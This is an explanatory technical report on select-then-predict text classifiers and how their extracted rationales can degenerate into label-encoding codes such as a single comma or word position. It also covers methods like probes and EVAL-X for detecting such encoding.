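# Select-then-predict models: how correct predictions can rest on meaningless rationales

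## How a select-then-predict model works

A select-then-predict model is a text classifier made of two neural networks. One network, the generator, takes a whole text and selects a few of its words. The other, the predictor, receives only those words and outputs a label. The selected words, called the rationale, serve as the model's explanation of its label. Researchers also call this approach selective rationalization or rationale extraction.

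A neural classifier may label a film review or a radiology report correctly, but a reader can't tell why from its millions of internal numbers. One remedy is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure estimates, after training, which words mattered to the classifier. This estimate can be wrong. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, instead built the selection of words into the classifier itself. Later papers call their model RNP, after the title, and still use it as the baseline. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, count RNP and its variants among the mainstream methods for making language models interpretable, and Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, apply the same select-then-predict design to images as well as text.

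### One review through the model

Lei and colleagues worked with beer reviews in which reviewers rate a beer's look, smell and other aspects separately. One reviewer calls a beer delicious and describes "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", limited carbonation and an aroma of caramel. The reviewer gave the look five stars and the smell four. Suppose the task is to predict the rating for look.

The generator first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. It then runs two recurrent networks over the text, one from left to right and one from right to left. Each network processes one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. At each word, the generator combines the two summaries into the probability that the word enters the rationale. It might give "ruby" a probability of 0.9 and "delicious" 0.2.

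The generator then tosses a weighted coin for each word. The results form the mask M, a string of zeros and ones. If the ones fall on the six words about the ruby color, those words are the rationale Z, and the rest of the review is the complement. The tosses are independent in the simpler version of the generator, while in the other version each toss depends on the earlier ones, which helps the generator select whole phrases.

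In symbols, this is Z = M ⊙ X, which multiplies the vector of each word in the text X by that word's digit in the mask M. An unselected word becomes a vector of zeros. Dai and Goebel's models add information about word positions after this masking, so the predictor still receives the place of each selected word in the text.

The predictor, which Lei and colleagues call the encoder, runs its own recurrent network over the rationale and outputs a number between 0 and 1. An output of 1 means five stars, so 0.9 means four and a half.

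### The training cost

Write y for the true rating, ŷ for the prediction and mₜ for the mask digit of word t. The cost of one review is

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ mₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

The squared error falls as the prediction improves. The middle term counts the selected words. The last term counts the places where the mask switches between zero and one, so it is small when the selected words are next to each other. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these two terms count relative to the squared error. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues tried λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁.

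With λ₁ at 0.0003, the ruby phrase incurs a penalty of 6 × 0.0003 = 0.0018 for its length and 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0012 for its two ends. A prediction of 0.9 adds a squared error of 0.01, for a total of 0.013. Six words scattered singly through the review would produce twelve switches, which alone would add a penalty of 0.0072. Penalties this small still matter because the prediction errors are also small. A network with access to the full text had a mean squared error of about 0.009.

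Without the length penalty, the generator could select the whole review, as Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) point out in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*. The model would then be an ordinary classifier. Many later versions set a target share of words to select and penalize the distance from it. When the label is a class, such as positive or negative, they also replace the squared error with cross-entropy, defined below.

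Lei and colleagues supervise the model only with ratings and never show it which words make up the correct rationale. During training, a selection counts as good if it is short and coherent and lets the predictor estimate the rating accurately.

### Training through a coin toss

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program computes how the loss would change if the parameter rose slightly, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires every step from parameter to loss to be smooth, but sampling a 0 or 1 for each word is not. If the probability for "ruby" rises from 0.70 to 0.71, the sampled digit almost always stays the same and very rarely jumps from 0 to 1, so there is no slope to follow. Only the generator has this problem, because everything after the mask is smooth in the predictor's parameters.

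The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly with the generator's probabilities. But a text of n words has 2ⁿ masks, and for a beer review of average length, about 145 words, that makes roughly 4 × 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the slope from a few sampled masks, using a policy gradient method from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. It rests on the identity

∂E[cost]/∂θ = E[cost × ∂ log p(M|X)/∂θ]

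where θ stands for the generator's parameters and E for the average over masks. In practice the program draws a few masks, runs the predictor on each, and lowers the probability of each drawn mask in proportion to its cost. Expensive masks lose more than cheap ones, so probability drifts toward the cheap ones. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because a single number scores a whole mask and gives no hint of which digit helped. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that its variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the sample.

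Their own method replaces the hard toss with a soft one. For a word with selection probability p, it computes

s = exp((log p + g₁)/τ) / [exp((log p + g₁)/τ) + exp((log(1 − p) + g₀)/τ)]

Here g₁ and g₀ are random numbers drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The only randomness comes from g₁ and g₀, which do not depend on the parameters, so s changes smoothly with p. Take p = 0.7, g₁ = 0.2 and g₀ = 0.5. At a temperature of 1, s is 0.63. At 0.1, it is 0.996, almost a definite yes. Lowering the temperature brings the values closer to binary but makes the gradients noisier, so training usually starts at a high temperature and reduces it. Dai and Goebel reduce it from 5 to 0.1.

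A soft value such as s = 0.63 leaves a word neither in the rationale nor out of it. The "straight-through" variant rounds s to 0 or 1 when it computes the prediction and uses the slope of the unrounded s when it computes the gradient. The gradient is then only an approximation, which most researchers accept in order to get a real selection. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, describe Gumbel-softmax as the most common choice in the field. Bastings and colleagues instead use a continuous distribution that often produces exactly 0 or exactly 1.

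### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Later papers state the training objective in terms of information theory. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label Y is. If half of all reviews are positive and half negative, the entropy is 1 bit. It falls to 0.47 bits if 90% are positive, because the label is easier to guess.

The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the rationale is known. Suppose the labels are balanced and every rationale points to the right label 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the reduction:

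I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Cross-entropy scores an actual predictor by averaging −log₂ q, where q is the probability the predictor gave to the true label. If the true odds are 90 to 10 and the predictor's odds are 70 to 30, the cross-entropy is 0.64 bits. Of that, 0.47 is uncertainty that no predictor could remove, and 0.17 is this predictor's misfit. Liu, Deng and colleagues split the training loss the same way, into the entropy H(Y|Z) plus the misfit. The misfit is never negative and is zero for an ideal predictor, so the lowest possible cross-entropy equals the entropy. They prove this last step separately in *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025).

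In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) formulate the maximum mutual information criterion as choosing the mask that maximizes I(Y;Z), subject to limits on length and breaks. The data fix H(Y), so maximizing the mutual information means minimizing H(Y|Z). With a well-fitted predictor, this amounts to minimizing the cross-entropy. According to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), if both networks are flexible enough, the best possible solution of the training problem is also the best by this criterion. Training may not find that solution, however.

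The criterion ranks selections only by how well they predict. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with three yes-or-no features: one that causes the label, one that the label causes, and one that depends on the other two but has no direct link to the label. Each feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, so the criterion does not rank the cause above the others.

### The beer reviews

Most of the evidence in this field comes from one website, BeerAdvocate. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, collected 1,586,259 of its reviews, with ratings for look, smell, taste, feel and overall impression. Later papers usually call look "appearance", smell "aroma" and feel "palate".

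McAuley and colleagues also needed people to mark which aspect each sentence discusses. Crowd workers' labels matched the researchers' own in only about 30% of cases, a kappa of 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then recruited two people who could answer questions about beer. Both labeled the same 1,000 reviews, containing 9,245 sentences, and reached a kappa of 0.93. These annotations became the standard test of rationales, and the version that Lei and colleagues used has 994 reviews. The annotations record what each sentence is about but not which words justify the rating.

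Ratings of different aspects are also correlated, at 63.5% on average, so a sentence about palate helps predict the rating for smell. Lei and colleagues reduced the problem by selecting 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings were less correlated. They dropped taste because it was still too correlated with the overall score.

Later experiments mostly turn the ratings into two classes. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, split the ratings at 0.6 and balanced the classes. In the version that Liu, Deng and colleagues use, the annotated words make up 18.5% of a review for appearance, 15.6% for aroma and 12.4% for palate. Their annotated reviews are overwhelmingly positive, with 923 positive and 13 negative for appearance, so any score against these annotations describes positive reviews almost exclusively.

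### Scoring a rationale

Accuracy is the share of labels that the predictor gets right. Most papers evaluate the rationale by comparing it with the words that annotators marked. Precision (P) is the share of selected words that the annotators marked. Recall (R) is the share of marked words that the generator selected. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). If the generator selects 20 words, the annotators marked 25, and 15 words are in both sets, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is about 67%.

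Researchers disagree about how much this overlap means. Dai and Goebel give the example of a model that diagnoses cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report, because its training data are biased. No doctor would mark that name, yet a rationale that contains it shows what the model relies on. Dai and Goebel prefer to measure accuracy at a fixed share of selected words. Liu, Deng and colleagues put overlap first because they worry that accuracy depends on too many things besides the rationale. The hospital example is fair, but accuracy is the weaker check for the failure this report discusses, since a predictor can be accurate on a meaningless rationale.

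Lei and colleagues reported their 2016 results as precision. They compared their model with a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier, here using single words and word pairs) and an attention model, which gives every word a weight and uses the highest-weighted words as its rationale.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
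| Attention model | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Generator, independent tosses | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Generator, dependent tosses | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

All the methods selected 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects. The method looked sound because it had learned to find the right sentences without training on marked ones, and because Bastings and colleagues got nearly the same figures (94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%) when they rebuilt it.

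The test was lenient, though. A selected word counts as correct if it lies anywhere in a sentence about the right aspect, so a comma there scores as well as "ruby". Yu, Chang and colleagues observe that each aspect often gets a single sentence with a clear verdict, so a generator can find it by topic alone. Precision also doesn't count the marked words that the generator missed. For smell, the generator selected 7% of the words and around 15.6% were marked, so recall could not have exceeded about 45%.

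Recent scores for the same basic model are much lower. Liu, Deng and colleagues report a precision of 75.0% for appearance and 46.3% for palate, with F1 scores of 66.5% and 51.2%. For aroma, precision averaged 67.0% with a standard deviation of 12.1 points over five training runs that differed only in their random seed. Some of the drop comes from the setup. For palate, the model selected 15.4% of the words, while annotators had marked 12.4%, which caps precision near 80%, still far above the reported 46.3%. The switch to two classes may matter too, since Yu, Chang and colleagues suspect that fine-grained ratings give the generator more feedback to learn from.

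### What cannot reach the predictor

The design provides a guarantee that Yu, Zhang and colleagues call "certification of exclusion", meaning that "any unselected input is guaranteed to have no contribution to prediction". An unselected word enters the predictor as zeros, so if the mask stays the same, replacing that word with any other doesn't change the output. An attention model offers no such guarantee, because a word with a low weight can still change the result. If the rationale for a five-star look is the phrase about the ruby color, the caramel aroma played no part in the predictor's calculation. The guarantee covers only the predictor, because the generator reads the whole review, including the sentence about caramel, before it fixes the mask.

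## Why a meaningless rationale can be sufficient

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) give an example in *FR* of a correct prediction from an uninformative rationale. A BeerAdvocate reviewer rated a cheap American beer poorly for aroma and wrote that "stale cereal grains dominate". RNP correctly predicted the negative label, but its rationale was a single dash. The review contains six dashes, five of which follow one-letter headings such as "s" for smell, and none indicates how the beer smells. By their account, the predictor had learned to identify the class by whether the rationale included a dash.

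Liu, Niu and colleagues show a similar case with a positive label. From a review of a "murky, semi-opaque honey" beer, RNP selected one full stop and correctly predicted a good rating for appearance. They call the example cherry-picked, so the two cases show that the failure occurs, but not how often it does.

### Sufficiency and degeneration

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues call a rationale sufficient if it predicts the label as well as the whole text does:

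P(Y|Z) = P(Y|X)

Sufficiency is stricter than equal accuracy because it applies to probabilities. If the whole review makes a positive label 90% likely, the rationale must make it 90% likely too. The rationale must also be compact, with limits on the number of selected words and the number of breaks between them. Another condition, comprehensiveness, concerns the words left out.

A rationale can be sufficient and compact without explaining anything. Yu, Chang and colleagues call this failure degeneration, in which the rationale encodes the probability of the label through trivial information such as punctuation or position. In their toy example, the text always determines the label, and the generator selects only the first word when the label is 0 and only the last word when it is 1. The predictor can then recover every label from the selected word's position, because unselected words stay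 in place as zeros. Deleting the zeros would not reliably prevent this, since the last token of a review is usually a full stop and the first usually isn't.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang et al., 2019) describes a code in which the generator selects one comma when the label is 0 and one full stop when it is 1. The code doesn't depend on where the punctuation appears in the text.

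Both toy codes have counterparts in trained models. The dash and the full stop from the beer reviews resemble the punctuation code. For the position code, *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its own sentence-selecting network degenerated in most cases. The failure tended to be positional and to involve the first sentence.

A code can also use words that look relevant. Yu, Chang and colleagues trained RNP on beer reviews cut down to the passage about appearance, and it tended to select color words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these passages begin with the color, so a generator could use some colors to signal a positive label and others a negative one. They call this a clue of degeneration, but it is weak evidence because color may affect how people rate a beer's look. The rationale was also not sufficient, since the model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared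 with 82.3% for a model given the full passage.

### A thousand reviews

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reviews, half are positive, half are negative, and every one contains a comma and a full stop. The generator classifies 90% of the reviews in each class correctly. It selects a comma from each review it classifies as positive and a full stop from each it classifies as negative. Chang, Zhang and colleagues assign the marks the other way round, but this makes no difference because either mark can stand for either class.

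| True label | Comma selected | Full stop selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Negative | 50 | 450 | 500 |

A predictor that outputs "positive" for a comma and "negative" for a full stop correctly labels 900 of the 1,000 reviews. The rationale therefore provides 0.53 bits of information about the label and leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A phrase that described the beer and indicated the right label 90% of the time would provide the same amount of information.

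The comma's presence carries 0 bits of information about whether a review is positive. All 1,000 reviews contain a comma and 500 of them are positive, so knowing that a review contains one leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty.

The 0.53 bits come from the generator's guess, which it based on the whole review. A less accurate guess would transmit less: 0.28 bits at 80% accuracy, 0.03 bits at 60% and nothing at 50%. No code can carry more information about the label than the review contains.

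The comma is a sufficient rationale in the strict sense only if the two marks reproduce the odds that the full text of each review supports. They do if every review supports odds of exactly 90 to 10. If some reviews are clear and others ambiguous, two marks can't encode the difference, and the generator needs a code with more than two values.

With Lei and colleagues' penalty weights, selecting one comma in the middle of a review also incurs a penalty of only 0.0015, half that of the six-word phrase about the ruby color. If both lead to equally good predictions, the comma gives the lower total loss.

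### Words that occur and words that the generator selects

In the example, a review that contains a comma has a 50% chance of being positive, but a review for which the generator selected a comma has a 90% chance. A reader who treats the rationale as evidence from the text assumes that these two probabilities are equal.

Liu, Niu and colleagues trace the problem to an overlooked approximation. Earlier researchers treated pairs of rationale and label as samples from P(Y,Z), but they come from P(Y,Z|g), where g is a particular generator. A pattern T that is independent of the label in the data, so that P(Y|T) = P(Y), can still be correlated with the label in the rationales g selects, even if the dataset itself has no spurious correlations.

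They call any such pattern T trivial, which is too broad. The word "not" may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, yet it reverses the meaning of "good" in "not good". Liu, Wang and colleagues use a stricter test, which counts a token as uninformative if adding it to any subset of the text's words leaves the probability of the label unchanged. This test plausibly still counts a comma that occurs in every review as uninformative, but it excludes "not".

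Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. A rationale tells the predictor two things: which words stand at certain positions, and that the generator selected those positions. Write v for the set of positions, a for the words there, and Eᵥ for an indicator that is 1 when the generator selects exactly v. Then

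P(Y | Z) = P(Y | Xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1)

If a rationale consists of the words a at positions v, those words alone support only the prediction P(Y | Xᵥ = a). An explanation is encoding if, for some share of texts, Eᵥ, which indicates whether the explanation selected v, provides information about the label beyond what the words at v provide.

Puli and colleagues prove that this requires two conditions. The words at v must not determine whether the generator selects them, and the label's probability must depend on whether it does. The comma meets both conditions. Among reviews whose only comma is the twelfth token, the generator selects that comma in some and not in others. Of the reviews where it selects the comma, 90% are positive, compared with 10% of those where it doesn't.

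In their medical example, an explanation method reads a patient's full record, then selects the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair color if a cold is likely. Neither fact helps to diagnose pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can diagnose the patient as accurately as the full record allows.

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) give an example with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, but the selector shows the sea for boats and the sky for islands, so the classifier can identify the class from the selector's choice. They measure a feature's information by its presence in the original images, and by that measure the sea carries none. They conclude that accuracy alone can't guarantee that the selected features are informative.

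The two probabilities can also differ when the selected words are meaningful. Puli and colleagues imagine movie reviews that also mention the reviewer's day, such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A generator could recognize the verdict from "not great" and then select "terrible", because that word more often accompanies a bad review. The rationale looks convincing but describes the day. This too is label encoding, because the choice of words passes on information that the words themselves do not provide. Degeneration is the extreme case, in which the words provide almost no information.

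### How much a short rationale can carry

Even under a strict length limit, a generator can encode the label in which words it selects. If it selects two words out of 100, it can choose among 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 masks, enough to carry about 12 bits, while a label with two classes needs only 1 bit. Selecting a single word still allows 100 masks, or about 6.6 bits.

Requiring the words to be adjacent doesn't help much either. If 15 words can be chosen from anywhere in a 100-word text, there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ possible masks, or 58 bits. If the words must be consecutive, there are only 86 masks, or 6.4 bits, but signaling one of two classes takes just one bit. A tight limit on the number of words does more harm to meaningful rationales than to codes, since one word is often too few to express a judgment but is enough to signal the class.

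In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this with images of handwritten digits. They trained L2X, a method that also trains a selector and a predictor together, to select one of the 784 pixels in each image. The predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, close to the 97.8% of a model given the whole image. One pixel shows very little of a digit's shape, but its position can carry up to 9.6 bits of information, more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits.

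### When a one-word code is optimal

A code might be possible without being the best solution. Jethani and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the best solution never selects more than one word, or more generally one feature. Let D be the number of words in the text and K the number of classes. Their Lemma 1 assumes that:

- the text fully determines the label;
- there are no more classes than words (K ≤ D);
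- the penalty on length rises with every additional word.

Under these conditions, a jointly trained generator and predictor select at most one word per text at the optimum. The setup also assumes that the networks can represent any code, and that the mask symbol never occurs in the data, so the predictor can always tell which positions the generator selected.

The predictor needs log₂ K bits to identify one of K classes. There are D masks that select a single word, so if K ≤ D, the generator can reserve a different position for each class. The generator works out the class from the full text and selects the word at the reserved position, and the predictor maps that position back to the class. Every prediction is then correct, so no other solution can predict better. Any solution that selects more words incurs a higher penalty without predicting better, so it can't be optimal.

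With two classes, the generator can use an even shorter code by selecting one word for one class and nothing for the other. This averages half a word per review if the classes are balanced. The dash case looks similar, since the predictor's output apparently depended on whether a dash was present.

The lemma allows the selected word to be meaningful. If "stale" always identified a bad aroma and some equally reliable word identified a good one, a generator could select those words and achieve the same objective value as the code. But real reviewers express their opinions in phrases and use many different words, so a meaningful rationale will usually need more than one word. By the lemma, such a rationale is strictly worse than the code.

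Beer reviews do not meet the first condition. Yu, Chang and colleagues reached only 87.59% accuracy on appearance with the full text, so some uncertainty remains. For such cases, Jethani and colleagues prove a weaker result, Lemma 3, in which the position of the selected word can encode a probability instead of a class. A 100-word review has 100 masks that select one word and one that selects none, enough to encode every whole percentage from 0 to 100. Lemma 3 shows that such a code exists, but not that training would favor it over every alternative.

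The condition on the length penalty holds for the original model of Lei and colleagues. It fails for many later versions, which penalize the distance from a target share of words. With a target of 15% in a 100-word text, selecting one word receives the same penalty as selecting 29. The penalty therefore doesn't favor a one-word rationale, but the generator can still hide a code among 15 words. That code receives the same length penalty as a meaningful rationale of 15 words.

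### What the failure requires

The argument so far assumes that the generator can infer the label, that the predictor adapts to the generator, and that the training objective scores only accuracy and the rationale's form. All three assumptions hold for the basic model, but each can be changed.

Yu, Chang and colleagues consider any cooperative model vulnerable in theory if its generator has enough capacity to predict the label accurately. RNP's generator reads the whole text, like an ordinary classifier, but never receives the label. To test the effect of giving the generator more information about the label, they gave it the prediction of a full-text classifier. With 10% of the words selected, accuracy rose from 82.05% to 87.10%, while precision against the human annotations fell from 86.14% to 68.37%. One would expect this pattern if the generator was encoding the prediction it received.

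A weaker generator has less information about the label to encode in its selections. If it scored each word in isolation, a comma would have the same selection probability in every review and couldn't signal the label. In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) describe an earlier model, A2R, whose generator comes close to this because it uses fixed word vectors and a linear scoring layer. They replaced that generator with the language model BERT and found that powerful generators typically make rationales less plausible, though their training method reduced the problem. But a generator that ignores context can't tell whether "terrible" describes the movie or the day.

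The comma example shows why the premise about the predictor matters. Suppose the predictor never trains on the generator's selections and instead outputs the true probability of each label given that the selected words occur in the review. It outputs 50% for a comma, and the cross-entropy is 1 bit instead of 0.47. The code no longer improves the predictions, so training does not reward the generator for using it. Jethani and colleagues conclude that training the predictor separately eliminates encoding.

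A predictor must adapt to the generator for a meaningless token such as a comma to work as a code, but not for every kind of encoding. A separately trained predictor would still respond to "terrible", so a generator could select that word to signal a bad movie. Puli and colleagues prove a related point with a synthetic dataset in which one bit determines which of two other bits sets the label, with 90% reliability. Suppose an explanation may contain only one bit. A method that reads the deciding bit and then selects the bit it points to is encoding, because its explanation leaves out the bit that determined the choice. Yet this method gets a better score from an ideal separately trained predictor than a method that always selects the deciding bit.

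Another option is to make the predictor simpler. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) treat explanation as a Lewis (1969) signaling game, in which a sender and a receiver both succeed if the receiver interprets the signal correctly. Their sender selects words to convey a separate classifier's decision. Their receiver is a simple linear model, because a more powerful one could do well even with bad explanations. It receives the words without their order, so it can't use a code based on position, but it can easily use one based on which tokens are selected, by giving a comma a positive weight and a full stop a negative one.

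Treviso and Martins therefore forbid the sender to select stopwords, common function words such as "the" and "of", to prevent what they call a trivial protocol. They also hide the classifier's decision from the sender most of the time, revealing it with a probability of 20% by the end of training. These measures remove the most obvious codes, but the sender could still select color words, and a sender that reads the whole text can often infer the decision without seeing it.

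The training objective doesn't measure whether a person could understand how the selected words relate to the label. Storek and colleagues consider this the underlying cause of meaningless rationales, because training encourages plausible rationales only on the assumption that they make the predictor more accurate. That assumption fails once the predictor can read a code. Adding a penalty for leaving useful words unselected would discourage the comma code, which leaves out nearly the whole review.

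Together the premises show that the objective permits meaningless rationales, and that under the conditions of Lemma 1 it favors one-word codes over longer explanations. They don't show that training will find such a code. Lei and colleagues' original experiments met all three premises, but the rationales still agreed well with the annotations, possibly because the model predicted ratings rather than classes.

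### Are ratings safer than classes?

Yu, Chang and colleagues argue that the finer feedback from ratings also makes such codes less likely. A simple calculation supports the idea. Suppose ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A code made of a comma and a full stop can distinguish only ratings in the upper half from those in the lower half. The predictor's best outputs are then 0.75 and 0.25, which leave a mean squared error of 1/48, or about 0.021. Lei and colleagues' full-text network had an error of about 0.009. A two-mark code that would be perfect for two classes is clearly inadequate here, although real beer ratings are not evenly spread, so the exact gap would differ.

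But a code with more signals would close the gap. In the same example, four signals would reduce the error to about 0.005. The mask has room for them, since a single selected word can be in any of 100 positions in a 100-word review. The difficulty is that both networks have to learn the same larger set of signals during training.

The experimental support is weak. When Yu, Chang and colleagues rebuilt RNP for the original rating task, its precision was 90.1% with 10% of the words selected, compared with 86.14% with two classes. The difference is about four points, and the measure counts a comma in the right sentence as correct, so it can't distinguish codes from explanations.

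They expected a similar benefit from a task with 19 classes, in which the model had to name the relation between two marked words in a sentence. They still found "quite a few cases" of degeneration. Their printed example is a sentence about four strains of avian influenza viruses that have caused human infections. The marked words are "viruses" and "infections", and RNP's rationale includes "viruses" but omits "infections". The rationale is incomplete but mostly relevant, so it is poor evidence of a code.

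## Testing trained models for encoded labels

The dash and the full stop from the beer reviews are two hand-picked cases. To search more systematically, researchers either train a second network to recover the model's decision from features that should be meaningless, or use an independent classifier to measure how much the selected words reveal about the label.

### Three forms of encoding

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the term "Trojan explanation" for a rationale that carries information in a way its reader would not expect. They describe three forms:

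- The mask alone gives away the label, as in the code based on the first and last words.
- The selected tokens stand for labels by an arbitrary rule, as in the comma code, or with many capital letters for one class and few for the other.
- One class is the default. The generator selects evidence for the other classes, and the predictor outputs the default class when it finds none.

A default class is easy to overlook because many of the rationales are meaningful. A generator could select real praise from positive reviews and filler from negative ones. This would be hard to detect with the annotated beer reviews, since nearly all of them are positive.

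Whether a signal counts as a Trojan depends on what the reader expects, and Jacovi and Goldberg see no limit to the number of possible Trojans.

### Recovering the decision from the mask

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for the first two forms of encoding in trained models. To test the mask, they trained a recurrent network to predict the model's decision from only the string of zeros and ones. To test for arbitrary tokens, they trained a small network to predict the decision from ten numbers describing the rationale's length, capitalization, and counts of commas, full stops, dashes and other symbols. As a baseline, they predicted the decision from the same statistics for the full text.

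The tests covered RNP and FRESH, a design by Jain and colleagues (2020) that trains the generator and the predictor one after the other. The table shows how often each probe predicted the decision correctly. IMDB contains film reviews, Elec contains reviews of electronics, AG News contains news articles on four topics, and Evidence Inference covers medical trials with three possible outcomes.

| Dataset | Chance | Mask, RNP | Mask, FRESH | Counts, full text | Counts, RNP | Counts, FRESH |
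|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 50.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% | 51.2% | 57.8% | 52.5% |
| Elec | 50.0% | 60.8% | 58.4% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 57.7% |
| AG News | 25.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 46.8% | 43.3% |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% | – | – | – |

On IMDB, a probe predicts RNP's decisions from the mask with 69.1% accuracy. If the decisions are evenly split between the classes, the mask carries at least 0.11 bits of information about the decision, out of a possible 1 bit. On Evidence Inference, the probe does no better than chance. If RNP's predictor relied on the mask alone, a good enough probe could recover every decision, so either the predictor also uses the selected words or this probe missed part of the pattern.

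However, masks can predict the decision better than chance without containing a code. A mask has one digit per word, so it reveals the length of the text, and negative reviews may be longer or state their verdict in a different place. FRESH suggests how much such correlations contribute, because its generator gets no feedback from the predictor, so training doesn't reward it for developing a code. Its masks still predict the decision better than chance on every dataset in the table. RNP's lead over FRESH is 15 points on IMDB but only about 2 on Elec, and FRESH is ahead on Evidence Inference, so only the IMDB result looks like a sizeable effect of joint training.

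The punctuation probe has a better baseline, the same counts taken from the full text. The counts from RNP's rationales predict the decision better than this baseline does, by 6.6 points on IMDB and 5.4 on AG News. The full text contains every comma and capital letter in the rationale, so the generator's choice must have added the extra information. Some of it may come from the rationale's length, which is one of the ten numbers but doesn't measure punctuation.

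Jacovi and Goldberg's result shows that these signals are available and that nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using them. They acknowledge that it doesn't prove the predictor does use them. Proving that would require an intervention, such as replacing the selected words while keeping the mask and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

### Color words as a possible code

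The color words that RNP selected from passages about a beer's appearance may be a case of arbitrary mapping. In that experiment, described in an appendix to *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues counted ratings above 0.5 as positive and kept the rationales very short by penalizing the model for selecting more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces.

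One positive review describes a dark-brown beer with a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", the foam that clings to the glass. RNP selected only the color. A second model, trained with an extra penalty for leaving useful words unselected, chose "huge tan" and "thick lacing". It was 80.4% accurate, compared with 76.4% for RNP, so the passages contained better evidence than RNP used. From a negative review, RNP selected "yellow" and two instances of "no", but also "really cloudy lots", which describes a fault.

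One could tell a code from weak but genuine evidence by comparing the share of positive reviews among all those that contain "dark-brown" with the share among those where the generator selects that word. Yu, Chang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### EVAL-X, an independent judge

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X, a test that makes this kind of comparison for a whole dataset. It uses a separate classifier, here called the judge, to estimate how well the selected words predict the label when the generator's choice of words carries no information.

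An ordinary classifier can't serve as the judge because it was trained only on full texts, so its output for a text with most words hidden is unpredictable. Training it on the model's own rationales would fix this, but the judge would then learn the code, a problem Jethani and colleagues point out in an earlier method called ROAR. In the example of the thousand reviews, it would learn to predict "90% positive" from a comma, just as the predictor did.

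EVAL-X therefore trains the judge q on random masks. It chooses q to maximize

E[log q(Y | R ⊙ X)], with each digit of R equal to 0 or 1 with probability 0.5

R is a mask made by tossing a fair coin for each word. The tosses don't depend on the text, so the pattern of hidden words contains no information about the label. Jethani and colleagues prove that, for any set of words, the best possible judge outputs the true probability of the label given that those words occur. For a comma that occurs in every review, that probability is 50%.

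After training, the judge receives the rationales that the model selected. If the model predicts the correct label 90% of the time and an ideal judge does so only 50% of the time, the other 40 percentage points come from how the model selects rationales.

Jethani and colleagues applied the test to handwritten digits. They evaluated L2X and INVASE, another jointly trained method, which penalizes each selected pixel. They also tested their own method, REAL-X (explained below), and BASE-X, a control that resembles REAL-X but trains its two parts jointly.

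| Method | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so L2X's single pixel barely helped the judge identify the digit. BASE-X signaled the digits 1 and 7 by selecting few or no pixels, which resembles a default class.

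The second test used chest X-rays, about half showing an enlarged heart and the rest normal. The methods selected square regions of each image. L2X's accuracy was 75.0% and BASE-X's was 74.3%, compared with 78.0% for a classifier that saw the whole image. The judge scored 54.0% on L2X's selections and 51.7% on BASE-X's. With only 300 test images, neither of the judge's scores is clearly different from guessing.

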